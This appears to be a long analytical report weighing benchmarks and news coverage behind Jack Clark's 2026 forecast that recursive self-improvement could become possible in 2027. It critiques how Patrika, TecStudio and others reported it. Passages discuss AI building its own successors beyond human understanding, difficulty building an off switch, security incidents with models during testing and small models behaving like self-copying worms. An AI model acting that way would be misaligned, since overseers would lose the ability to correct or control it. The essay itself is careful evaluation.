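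Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals people had written for an Anthropic research fellowship. They had Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have prompted these proposals, added some questions of their own, and kept 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, or 135 total. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each set of three, first alone, then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

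When two researchers compared proposals written for the same question, their initial preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which the rater felt strongly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the text.

Baig and colleagues included only pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs in the benchmark. They estimate that other researchers agree with the benchmark's answer 77% of the time, so this figure describes people's performance on the clearest cases.

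Even on these cases, models did badly. The best of 19, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. All the others scored within the range that guessing would produce. One of them was Opus 5, evidently the same model as the Opus 5.0 that scored slightly above the expert baseline on TasteVal. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but did not reliably help the other models.

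Some of this failure has little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question printed above it, although they, like the researchers, were told not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same setting, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is far worse than guessing. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A model that follows the prompt too closely may judge proposals poorly for a reason that developers can fix.

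Models with greater general ability did not reliably score higher. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score can be off by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Even so, successive models' scores show no sign of the rapid improvement seen on TasteVal.

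When Jaffe and Sherburn used their TasteVal result in a forecast of AI progress, they assumed that the parts of taste they had not measured, such as choosing problems, were improving as fast as the parts they had. The TASTE results are some evidence against this assumption, which the TasteVal paper does not support with any evidence. Nearly all the models tested in TASTE scored close to chance, although they were released between October 2025 and August 2026, a period in which TasteVal scores rose severalfold. However, the two scales are not directly comparable, and the small number of pairs could hide slow progress.

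It is unclear how much TASTE reveals about good judgement, because the researchers' preferences might be wrong. *rTaste* (2026), a paper on the early-stage judgement of AI research agents, notes that such judgements are made without outcomes. If a model prefers a proposal that the researchers disliked, nobody knows which project would have succeeded. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to give a considered opinion. TASTE is therefore better evidence that models cannot yet stand in for human reviewers than that they would choose worse projects. TasteVal, by contrast, checks every choice against a result but leaves out choices that have no quick result.

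### Proposing research: IdeaTaste

In November, a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University published *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses what researchers went on to do instead of asking people which ideas they like. The group collected the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (AI models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. AI agents searched these papers and wrote proposals for new work, which the group then compared with papers that researchers in the same fields published between January and August 2026.

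The comparison has two parts. Citation matching measures how much the proposals draw on the same earlier papers as the new human work. Idea matching breaks each document into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model then judges whether each of these elements in a human paper also appears in one of the proposals most similar to that paper. Rare matches count for more, because many papers share a type of contribution but few share a plan.

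Human papers do not match one another closely either, so Zhong and colleagues use the overlap among them as the human level. In machine-learning systems, for example, human papers score 13.56% against each other on ideas. Across six models and more than 90,000 proposals, the agents averaged about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The gap did not narrow much when the agents received an overview of the field, read each other's proposals, or produced up to 17 times as many proposals.

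A low match could mean that the agents had found good ideas that people had missed. To check this, experts reviewed the agents' proposals and the human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. This makes it less likely that the agents were ahead of their field. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, though, because the papers describe work that researchers had finished and thought worth publishing, while the proposals were untested plans.

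Some newer models also have lower idea scores than an older one. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 5.95% in machine-learning systems under its best set-up, or 44% of the human level. Claude Haiku 4.5, released six months later, scored 2.30%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, scored 2.32%. It is hard to believe that research taste has declined while models have improved in most other ways, so idea matching probably measures something besides taste. Agreement with a field can also reflect its fashions, so a scientist with excellent taste might score poorly in the year before everyone else caught up.

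IdeaTaste divides the problem differently from Hadfield-Menell. Its agents' proposals matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is less finding a direction than turning it into a concrete approach. On TasteVal, however, the best models found approaches that beat the experts' when the problem was already chosen.

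The choice of models explains some of this conflict. At least four of the six models in IdeaTaste are older or lighter ones, such as Haiku and Flash-Lite, and none of those four is among TasteVal's leaders. Feedback probably explains some of it too. An agent in IdeaTaste had to write its plan without running anything, whereas a model in TasteVal could propose a mediocre first experiment and improve on it a couple of dozen times. If feedback accounts for much of the difference, Hadfield-Menell was right that the models' success depends heavily on the score, but the score hides weakness in choosing a method as well as in choosing a problem.

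Hall and Myers tested how well models choose questions and design studies in one field, empirical political economy, using their benchmark SnyderBench. They found in November that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is close to the division Hadfield-Menell had in mind, and the models were newer than most of those in IdeaTaste. However, most human researchers would probably also fail to pick better questions than a leader of their field.

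## Clark's revision of 12 October 2026

Clark's new forecast is the last sentence of the item on TasteVal in *Import AI 476*. He wrote that he now thought it "more likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027", where he had previously thought 2028 more likely. He gave no probability there or in the next six issues (477 to 482).

### How much the forecast changed

"More likely" could mean that 2027 is now more likely than any other single year. In May, Clark gave 2027 and 2028 about a 30% chance each. If he moved five percentage points from 2028 to 2027, the chances would be 35% for 2027 and 25% for 2028, with 40% left for later years or never. On this reading, he would still think the odds were about two to one that 2027 would end without RSI.

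It could also mean that he now thinks RSI will probably be possible by the end of 2027. That would be a much larger change, from 30% to over 50%. The second half of his sentence fits this reading slightly better. In May he told Axios that the event was "more likely than not" by the end of 2028, while his written figures didn't make 2028 clearly more likely than 2027. But the October sentence lacks the words "than not", and someone whose estimate had risen that much in five months would probably have said so.

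On either reading, his probability for 2027 has gone up. He didn't say by how much, or whether his 60% for the end of 2028 had risen too. That makes the October forecast harder to score against other people's than the May one, and closer to a remark about which way his view is moving.

Clark also described the event differently. In May he forecast a system that could plausibly build its own successor, and in October he forecast "full RSI". "Full" probably excludes the partial forms that he also calls RSI. Two issues earlier, for example, he had described an "outer RSI loop" at the Chinese company Zhipu, where the GLM-5.3 model did much of the engineering needed to launch a smaller model but people set the objectives and limits.

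"Become possible" is a looser condition, because a company could have a system capable of RSI and decide not to run it. Five days after the revision, in a lecture at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok, Clark said laboratories would have to decide how much oversight to apply to AI-driven AI research. If they chose caution, 2027 could end without an AI-built successor and the forecast might still have been right.

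Clark gave another forecast between May and October, in an essay written with Marina Favaro. The June essay, *When AI builds itself*, warned that RSI could come within two years or even sooner, according to 龙's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*. Two years from June 2026 is mid-2028. In the essay's introduction, Anthropic says only that RSI could arrive before most institutions are prepared for it. Both statements use "could", which is compatible with almost any odds, so neither shows that Clark had changed his mind by June.

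### The reasons he gave

Clark argues for the new date in one short paragraph. He begins with his claim in May that creativity was a key variable in how fast AI systems could become able to improve themselves. He then quotes his earlier statement that AI had not yet shown creativity in a major way.

The October version slightly alters the quotation, replacing "creativity and heterodox insights", which Clark had found missing in May, with "creativity" in square brackets. The difference matters because a model can be creative by cleverly combining known methods, while a heterodox insight goes against what a field believes. Evidence of clever combination is much easier to find.

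He next cited two developments since May: a "tremendous advancement" in AI's ability to make "creative-seeming math breakthroughs", and "some signs" from benchmarks like TasteVal that models are getting better at AI research. Judging by this wording, he gave mathematics more weight than TasteVal, even though the item is about TasteVal and he cited no mathematical result. He used nothing else from the issue in his argument. For instance, the first item reports that the best model scored 53.6 on a test of intuitive visual reasoning, compared with 93.1 for people, but he drew no conclusion about RSI from it.

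Clark probably had in mind mathematics he had discussed elsewhere. That summer, in *Import AI 467*, he had described how OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten open problems, in fields ranging from group theory to lattice cryptography. In the Bangkok lecture he mentioned AI's part in proposed solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture. His best example in May had been one mildly interesting solution to an Erdős problem. The evidence of AI creativity in mathematics had therefore become far stronger in five months, and "creative-seeming" is, if anything, a cautious description.

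It is less clear that this creativity carries over to AI research. In the summer, Clark wrote that OpenAI's results could show either creative intuition or that AI can solve extremely hard problems once people have chosen the direction. He added that it "remains to be seen" whether AI can come up with its own questions. In the October paragraph, he leaves out the second reading.

In the lecture, Clark linked the two fields by arguing that doing science at the frontier implicitly tests creativity, and that AI systems which pass this test should be expected to do well in many other fields, "including certainly AI research itself". This expectation is reasonable, since the same general-purpose models do both kinds of work, but leading models' near-chance scores on the TASTE benchmark give some reason to doubt it.

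The argument also depends on continued progress, because Clark did not claim that existing models could already build their successors. In May he had written that models might become creative enough to replace human researchers' ideas if scaling trends continued. In October he reported TasteVal's three-month doubling time but did not use it to project a date.

Extending the trend gives little help in choosing between 2027 and 2028. From October 2026 to the end of 2027 is about 15 months, or five doublings, which would raise the best compute multiplier from 2.30 to about 74. At the slow end of the confidence interval it would reach about 18, and at the fast end about 1,000. Nobody knows which of these numbers, if any, would mean that a model could train a frontier successor. A fast trend is a reason to expect RSI sooner, but Clark would need such a threshold to derive a particular year from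 it.

### From experimental taste to creativity

Clark opens the item on TasteVal by claiming that AI systems are developing more of the "creative intuitions" that researchers associate with good scientific taste. The word "creative" is his own and doesn't appear in the passages he quotes from the benchmark. He says that TasteVal measures only the experimental part of taste, but not that Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented component in any of the entries they had classified. He also doesn't mention the objections to the word "taste", which researchers had begun to raise six days earlier.

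The lack of invention may weaken Clark's case, depending on whether his forecast requires AI to be creative. His May essay said RSI might not require creativity, but also gave the lack of it as the reason not to expect RSI in 2027.

If methodical work is enough, without invention, TasteVal supports an earlier date quite directly, because it shows models getting through ordinary experiments with much less computing time. If some invention is necessary, TasteVal offers no evidence of it, and the argument rests on mathematics alone. Either way, the benchmark doesn't show that models have gained the creativity they lacked in May. The argument from methodical work is the better one, and Clark had already made most of it in May, but in October he argued from creativity instead.

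Even together, the mathematical results and TasteVal do not show the creativity in AI research that Clark had asked for in May. The mathematical results suggest creativity in another field, while TasteVal shows skill at AI research without invention. The summer issue that covered OpenAI's ten problems also covered a direct test of creativity in AI research.

That test was *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by researchers at Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and eight other organisations. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. Claude Opus 4.8, running as an agent with ample resources,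 tried to answer each question, and the papers' authors graded its work as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both attempts, one of them strongly. The agent had managed the engineering, but they found no new contribution, poorly motivated experiments and impenetrable prose. The agent had settled on a narrow approach very early, failed to act on feedback about its experimental design, and struggled to abandon ideas that weren't working. Clark called the study "a somewhat bearish signal" for short RSI timelines and wrote that the singularity could be delayed. He connected it with an earlier experiment at Anthropic, in which AI agents made much less progress unless a person first gave them good directions to explore.

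*Import AI 476* doesn't mention this study, which bears on creativity in AI research more directly than anything Clark cites there. He could have argued that newer models had made its findings out of date, since Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on TasteVal. Two papers are also a tiny sample, and the graders may have been harsh because they were judging a rival treatment of their own question. On TasteVal, however, the newer Fable 5.1 showed the same reluctance to abandon ideas.

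This omission is the biggest weakness in Clark's case for the new date. To weigh all the evidence together, as he had set out to do in May, he needed to explain why the good news since the summer outweighed the bad.

Clark may well have had more reasons than he gave. In the issue before the revision, he discussed an analysis by Toby Ord of "swarms", groups of AI agents that work on one task in parallel. Ord found that using ten times as many agents achieves roughly as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Clark concluded that swarms could make an explosive, RSI-driven increase in AI capabilities more likely. In the same issue he called 2026 a year of "warning shots" about automated AI research. He used neither point in his argument for 2027.

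Clark also works at Anthropic, which has unreleased models. *Import AI 480* reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence used one of them to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008 and concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. In May Clark had said his reasoning came mainly from public information, but he didn't say this about the October revision. If he was relying partly on what he had seen inside Anthropic, readers can't assess that evidence.

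### Later issues of the newsletter

Clark has not since withdrawn the 2027 date or put odds on it. The published text of the Bangkok lecture gives no year for RSI, although he told his audience that the singularity had begun. That is a different claim, because in *Import AI 480* he defined the singularity as the period in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results, which could happen while people still direct the building of every new model.

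Clark came closest to restating the forecast in *Import AI 478*, when he discussed ProgramBench, a test of writing whole programs that Arun Rao had cited in May. By then Opus 5.5 had fully rebuilt 18.5% of the 200 programs, up from none in May, and had come close on 70.5%. Clark expected models to have more or less mastered the test by the end of 2027. The result weakens Rao's argument from low scores, but ProgramBench tests engineering, which Clark already thought AI could largely automate.

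The same issue has an item headed "What RSI looks like", about the start-up Mirendil. One researcher there, working with AI, trained a language model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million in computing. Clark estimated that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more. The project is an impressive case of AI speeding up a human researcher, but the researcher was still in charge, and Mirendil said it had not reached fully autonomous RSI. So it is not the small-scale proof of concept that Clark had predicted in May.

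*Import AI 481* covered FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks in which an agent gets a small budget for data and computing time and decides how to spend it. With $10 per task, Opus 5.5 improved the average score by 45.4 points and a human researcher by 56. With $200, the figures were 58.8 and 66.1. The larger budget narrowed the gap, but Opus 5.5, which had beaten the best experts on TasteVal, still trailed one researcher when it had to plan the whole job. Clark didn't discuss the gap. He took the results as a sign that AI systems would be able both to build themselves and to "creatively sub-contract" parts of the work.

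In *Import AI 482*, Clark reported that models had improved at judging whether a result means anything, one of the weaknesses TasteVal had exposed. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had asked models to measure a material's thermal properties using a simulator, without telling them that it was sometimes wrong. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and the new Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting, and older models failed altogether. Clark saw this as evidence that the most powerful models are becoming properly sceptical of their own instruments. The result supports his view that models are getting better at research, but people had again set the problem, and he drew no conclusion from it about the date.

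## How news outlets reported the 2027 date

Clark's new date reached Indian newspaper readers within three days, through a short article in the Hindi daily Patrika on 15 October. The full headline of *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026) translates as "Recursive self-improvement: the pace of technology may outrun the limits of the human mind". Ten days later, Rockweew (2026) gave a longer account in *Capacidade de pesquisa de IA dobra a cada 3 meses*, on the Brazilian technology site TecStudio. According to its headline, AI's research capacity is doubling every three months and Anthropic has brought self-improvement forward to 2027.

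The Decoder, which had covered Clark's forecast in May, also ran an article on the new date. Rockweew links to that article and credits it for a chart of the TasteVal results, so TecStudio's report drew on it for at least the chart. Patrika credits no other outlet. It names Clark and P-Zero Research but not Import AI, and it quotes nothing Clark wrote, so readers would not have known where to check the forecast.

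### What they said Clark had predicted

Clark had written that RSI was "more likely" to become possible in 2027, having previously favoured 2028. Both reports softened this. Patrika said AI could gain the ability to turn itself into better AI without human help by 2027, and Rockweew wrote that RSI could arrive as early as that year. "Could" fits almost any probability, so readers learn which year Clark named but not that he thought it the more likely one. The omission is minor, because Clark gave no probability himself.

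Patrika also made the change look bigger than it may have been by calling the new date a full year earlier than the old one. This treats each forecast as a single date, but The Decoder had reported in May that Clark already put the odds at 30% by 2027. Someone who read only Patrika would probably assume that he had previously ruled out 2027.

Patrika's description of what would happen in 2027 was closer to Clark's forecast than Rockweew's was. Clark forecast that RSI would "become possible", and Patrika also wrote of an ability. Rockweew defined RSI as the point at which AI systems develop their own successors and wrote that it could arrive in 2027. If a laboratory had a system that could develop its own successor but kept it from doing so, Clark's forecast would have come true, but Rockweew's version would not.

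TecStudio's headline also credits the forecast to Anthropic, although the article attributes it to Clark, who published it in his newsletter as his own view. A reader who saw only the headline could mistake the forecast for a company announcement, or even a change in a product schedule.

The two reports give different reasons for the change. Near the top of the article, Rockweew writes that the TasteVal figure led Clark to move his date. This gives the benchmark more weight than Clark did, since he mentioned mathematics first and more emphatically. Rockweew later adds that Clark has always treated creativity as the deciding factor, which is an overstatement because he argued in May that AI might automate its own development without radical new ideas.

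Patrika does include the mathematics, but as a fact about AI rather than as one of Clark's reasons. In its last paragraph, Patrika says that people had expected AI to take a long time to develop original creativity, but that its creative solutions to hard new problems have proved it is developing logical thinking and no longer just follows instructions. Clark had written only of "creative-seeming" breakthroughs. Patrika's claim is more certain than his, and it shifts from creativity to logical reasoning, which a system can do without being creative.

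### What they said about TasteVal

The table compares the two reports with Clark's newsletter and with the abstract of the TasteVal paper by Jaffe and Sherburn.

| | Primary texts | Patrika | Rockweew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the forecast | Clark thinks 2027 "more likely", having previously favoured 2028, and gives no probability | Could happen by 2027, but is still a possibility and not a reality | Could happen as early as 2027 |
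| What TasteVal tested | Designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, on a fixed problem | "Experimental research ability", with no explanation | Designing experiments and interpreting results, but not choosing the problem |
| Efficiency of Opus 5.5 | 2.3 times the expert baseline, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37 | No figure or interval | 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Human comparison | The best expert attempt on each of eight tasks, from 24 experts | The level of 24 human scientists | The best expert attempt on each of eight tasks, from 24 experts |
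| Cost | One model run costs about 1/30 of an average expert run | 1/30 of the scientists' cost | One model run costs about 1/30 of an average expert run |
| Pace of improvement | Efficiency doubles every 3.0 months, final performance every 14.6 months | Doubles every three months | Efficiency doubles every three months |
| Maker of the leading model | The abstract names Opus 5.5 but not its maker | Anthropic | Anthropic |

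Patrika's biggest error concerns the experts. It reports that Opus 5.5 performed at the level of 24 human scientists at a thirtieth of their cost. If this means that the model did about as well as a typical member of the group, it understates the result. Opus 5.5 finished ahead of a baseline made up of the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks, so at most eight of the 24 experts can have contributed to it.

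TasteVal compares single runs with single attempts, and the saving of about 97% is on one run, not on a team's combined wages. Many readers will instead have understood that one model did the work of 24 people, especially with the remark about cost in the same sentence. The word "reportedly" doesn't help, because it signals doubt about whether the result is true but doesn't clarify what it means.

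Rockweew describes the baseline correctly and explains why taste is measured in computing time. Computing power for experiments is the bottleneck in AI research, so a researcher who picks the right experiments and interprets them correctly needs less of it to reach the same result. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the computing power they needed. Rockweew adds that the uncertainty is large and that the model's lead would be slim at the low end of the interval.

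A multiplier of 2.3 means that the model needs about 43% of the expert's computing time. At the bottom of the interval it needs about 87%, which would be a slim lead, and at the top about 23%. The test therefore did not establish "less than half", which is only the central estimate, and Rockweew gives readers enough information to see that. Patrika declares in a subheading that AI is beating human experts and gives no sense that the lead might be small.

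Both reports lead their accounts of the results with the three-month doubling and leave out the slower trend, though both trends are in the same abstract. This omission matters more than the missing interval in Patrika, because the slower trend is only about 77% growth a year, while the faster one is sixteenfold. TecStudio's headline, "research capacity doubles every three months", wrongly suggests that the models' results are getting twice as good each quarter. A reporter could still defend choosing the faster figure, since Clark cited it.

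Patrika was more careful than TecStudio's headline in specifying "experimental" research ability, but it did not explain the word, and few readers would guess that it excludes deciding what to study. Rockweew listed the three parts of research taste and pointed out that TasteVal tests only two of them. It wrote that the model is given a research direction instead of having to choose one, though many regard that choice as the heart of scientific intuition. This is close to Hadfield-Menell's criticism, in language a general reader can follow.

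Rockweew also reports TasteVal's own caveat about the growth rate. The tasks are cheap and quick to check, and AI laboratories can improve their models most easily on tasks like that. Models may therefore be getting better at TasteVal faster than at research whose results take months to arrive or are hard to judge. If so, the three-month doubling time is accurate for these tasks but too short for research taste in general. This matters for Clark's argument, which depends more on the speed of improvement than on how any one model compares with the experts.

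Readers of both accounts could also easily miss that TasteVal tested whether models could plan and interpret experiments, not whether they could develop their own successors. Patrika lists three steps in RSI directly below the test result: a model researches AI as good as itself or better, it builds a more powerful AI, and that AI produces a still better generation. Patrika doesn't tell readers that TasteVal covered only part of the research step and none of the building.

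Rockweew lists the subjects TasteVal covers, including selecting training data, pre-training and fine-tuning language models, training on human preferences, and defending models against adversarial attacks. A system building its successor would have to handle all of these. But TasteVal tests them one at a time, on tasks small enough to run on a single chip, so success on each is weaker evidence that a system could build its successor than the list suggests.

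Both reports call Clark a co-founder of Anthropic and identify Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's, so readers could work out that his company made the leading model. Rockweew adds that the company uses the model internally. Patrika doesn't mention that Clark would benefit if people believed the forecast. This omission would be worse if Anthropic had run the test, but P-Zero Research ran it, so Clark's interest affects how much to trust his interpretation more than how much to trust the result.

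### Patrika's unnamed experts

Patrika attributes a paragraph on the dangers of RSI to unnamed "experts". Their main concern is that safety work will fall behind the technology. They warn that when AI advances several generations in a day without people, scientists will have no time to understand its decisions, code or thinking. They add that once the system is a complete black box, even building an off switch could be difficult.

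The general worry is serious, but Patrika attributed it to no one. It could have cited Clark himself, who warned in May that small errors in safety methods build up over the generations. That would have given readers a source to check and told them that the man making the forecast shares the worry.

Patrika's claim of "several generations in a single day" appears in neither Clark's item of 12 October nor the TasteVal abstract, and current practice is far slower. A single TasteVal run can take 40 hours of chip time, and Mirendil's language model took months. An automated laboratory with far more chips could work much faster, but Patrika gives no argument that it could cut months to hours.

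Patrika also writes that once RSI arrives, technological progress will be completely free of the limits of the human mind. Even if that is true, the physical limits that Arun Rao pointed to in May remain, and TecStudio's account of TasteVal starts from the idea that computing power is the bottleneck in AI research. Removing people from the research would not produce more computing power, at least not at first.

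Patrika does correctly say, in one sober sentence, that RSI is still a possibility and not a reality. The sentence comes early in the article, directly after the claim about the human mind. But readers learn from it only that RSI hasn't happened yet, which the forecast already implied. They still don't learn how likely anyone thinks it is. Further down, the article describes the dangers that follow "when" AI improves itself, rather than "if" it does.

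### Clark in Bangkok

Clark spoke twice that week at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok, but coverage of those appearances dealt with topics other than the 2027 date. Folha de S.Paulo's *Executivo da Anthropic compara IA sem regras a carro de corrida* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported his remarks of Friday 16 October. Clark said he was struck that the toys he buys for his children are more tightly regulated than the superintelligence he works with. He compared the industry to Formula 1 at night, perhaps in cars without brakes, and complained that nobody seemed willing to put up a barrier. He also said President Trump opposes regulation and China does not.

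The story does not mention 2027, RSI or TasteVal. It puts Clark's appeal in the context of an industry summit in Dublin two days earlier, where calls to put safety first had dominated, and of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. It also cites an Anthropic report suggesting that small models might be only months away from behaving like worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from device to device. These are good reasons to want regulation soon, but the story omits another that Clark had published four days earlier. If he is right about 2027, legislators have little more than a year before AI can build its own successors.

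In other respects, AFP told readers more than Patrika did. Folha de S.Paulo noted that Anthropic had proposed international coordination to slow the whole industry, including Chinese competitors, but that nothing had come of it and the companies were still racing to attract as much investment as they could. This gave readers the commercial context for Clark's warning. AFP did not remark on Clark's description of his daily work as involving "literal" superintelligence, although that claim about the present is much bolder than his forecast for 2027.

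The next day, Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture and told his audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that the singularity had begun. In the text he published in his newsletter, he wrote that for most of the past half-century countries had employed more and more researchers while each produced less, as if ideas were getting harder to find. He said AI could reverse this by automating part of the work. He focused on the benefits and left most of the risks for later newsletters.

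Clark's lecture could easily have led a reporter to think that recursive self-improvement had already arrived. He recalled spending years trying to convince people that AI might one day alter national security, change the course of the economy and perhaps gain the ability to build itself. Then he said, "Well, the moment has arrived." But when he listed what had arrived, he said only that AI is "contributing to its own development", a weaker claim than that it can build itself. Programmers' tools have contributed to AI's development for years, and AI can contribute while people still make every important decision.

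Clark also quoted the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, on an ever shorter time scale. This is very nearly a description of RSI. Clark's own conclusion was looser: science as a whole would speed up "in the coming years", and this would feel confusing. Under Vinge's definition, "The singularity is here" would mean that AI had begun to build better AI. That would contradict the forecast Clark had made five days earlier, unless the singularity can begin before RSI does. Clark did not explain this in the published text, but he may have said more on the day, because he noted that the text leaves out the parts he ad-libbed.

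The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 published a profile on 18 October with a title that roughly means "From reporter to billionaire, the ace arts graduate who bet right on the singularity". It opens with Clark's declaration in Bangkok and goes on to his picture of the future, in which one human scientist leads hundreds or thousands of AI scientists. The world now has about ten million researchers and might one day have a billion virtual ones, which would be a hundred for each human researcher. A person still leads every team in this picture, whereas RSI involves no people.

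The title presents the singularity as a bet that Clark has already won. In support, the article cites his record of being right early, and some of its evidence is good. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled that when he was a doctoral student, Clark was the only technology reporter whose messages he kept answering, because Clark read the papers and asked serious technical questions. While still a journalist, Clark noticed that nearly all AI researchers used Nvidia's chips and tried to get Bloomberg to run a story about it. His editor advised him not to leave for OpenAI and later admitted that the advice was wrong.

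This record is a reason to take Clark seriously, but it is less useful for judging the 2027 date. Clark saw in 2016 that AI would become important, but that doesn't show he can predict the year it will be able to replace its own developers. Profiles of people who made fortunes from early bets also tend to leave out their failed predictions. The article puts Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion, citing September's Forbes list of the richest Americans, and presents it as the reward for his foresight.

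凤凰网 came very close to reporting the forecast. Its profile of Clark includes a picture of the latest issue of his newsletter, Import AI, to show that he still writes it despite his wealth. The caption gives the issue's date as 12 October, and Clark moved his forecast to 2027 in that issue.

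## What TasteVal leaves open about models building their successors

A model could lead the TasteVal ranking and still be unable to build its own successor, because the benchmark tests only part of that work. How much this matters for Clark's forecast depends on which parts are missing and on whether other evidence covers them. Building a frontier model involves at least five kinds of work:

- Choosing problems, which TasteVal leaves out because every model starts from a fixed problem.
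- Planning experiments, which it tests one experiment at a time on a single chip.
- Writing code, which the same Coder does for every model and every expert in the main test.
- Running large training jobs on many chips at once, which it does not test.
- Judging the result, which it tests in part, since the model interprets each experiment but a script scores it, usually in under ten minutes.

The gap in coding is the least serious. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 write its own code, it did about as well as it had with a separate Coder. Several benchmarks on Clark's May list also already tested programming.

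Scale is a bigger problem, because a compute multiplier of 2 means that a model reaches the same score in half the time on the same chip, not with half as many chips. A longer run gives a researcher more rounds to learn from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. A company with thousands of chips therefore has to commit to many experiments before seeing any results. Being able to predict those results helps, but models improved only gradually on TasteVal's separate prediction test.

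Judging a successor is also harder than reading a TasteVal report. No single score measures how good a new frontier model is, so its developers have to decide which evaluations to trust, and they may not learn for months that they chose badly.

TasteVal is still relevant to the forecast, because evidence about one step can change the odds of the whole if people had doubted that step. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that models will plan experiments well enough by the end of 2027 and, if they do, a 75% chance that they will manage everything else. The chance of both is 30%, the figure Clark gave in May. If TasteVal raises the 40% to 60%, the total rises to 45%. Even certainty about planning experiments would raise it only to 75%, and the maximum is lower for anyone with more doubt about the other steps. Someone as doubtful about those steps as Arun Rao was in May could accept the whole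 TasteVal result and barely change their forecast.

### Experimental taste in two forecasting models

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into two existing models of AI progress to estimate how much it should change a forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones including fully automated coding and superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this model, once AI has automated coding, the speed of further progress depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable.

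Better taste gets more progress out of the same chips. That progress produces a more capable model, which has even better taste. This loop may weaken or strengthen over time. The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research arrive sooner than the last.

A made-up example shows why the word "singularity" fits. If one doubling takes eight months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, the next two take six months and four and a half months. However many doublings follow, the total stays under 32 months, so on paper progress becomes infinite by then. In practice, something outside the model, such as the supply of chips, would prevent that.

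To use TasteVal in this model, Jaffe and Sherburn had to relate taste to general capability instead of time. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since GPT-5.2's release, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before. Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for the model assumed a doubling about every 8 points.

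Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with 4.6 raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late November 2028, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

These are large shifts, but the measurement behind them is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so even if every other assumption holds, TasteVal's evidence doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's original estimate of 8. The new median date for superintelligence also falls after 2027, although that is a more demanding milestone than the one Clark forecast.

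The exercise assumes that the trend since December 2025 will continue throughout the forecast period, which extends less than ten months of data over several years. It also assumes that the parts of research taste TasteVal does not measure improve as fast as the parts it does, but the near-chance scores on TASTE count against that. A third assumption is that each point of general capability improves experimental taste as much in a frontier laboratory as it does on TasteVal, despite the difference in scale. TasteVal notes that its results are upper bounds if problem selection improves more slowly.

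The other model comes from *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), in which Tom Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could speed up algorithmic progress on its own. Research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, so each gain in capability has to bring enough extra research effort to produce the next. They put the required increase in effort at 0.154 per ECI point in logarithmic terms, or about 17%. They estimated the actual increase from AI developers' reported speed-ups at about 0.09, too little for the gains to sustain themselves. They left research taste for later work.

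TasteVal supplies a figure for the missing part. A doubling every 4.6 points raises the effective amount of computing available for experiments by

*ln 2 ÷ 4.6 = 0.151 per ECI point*

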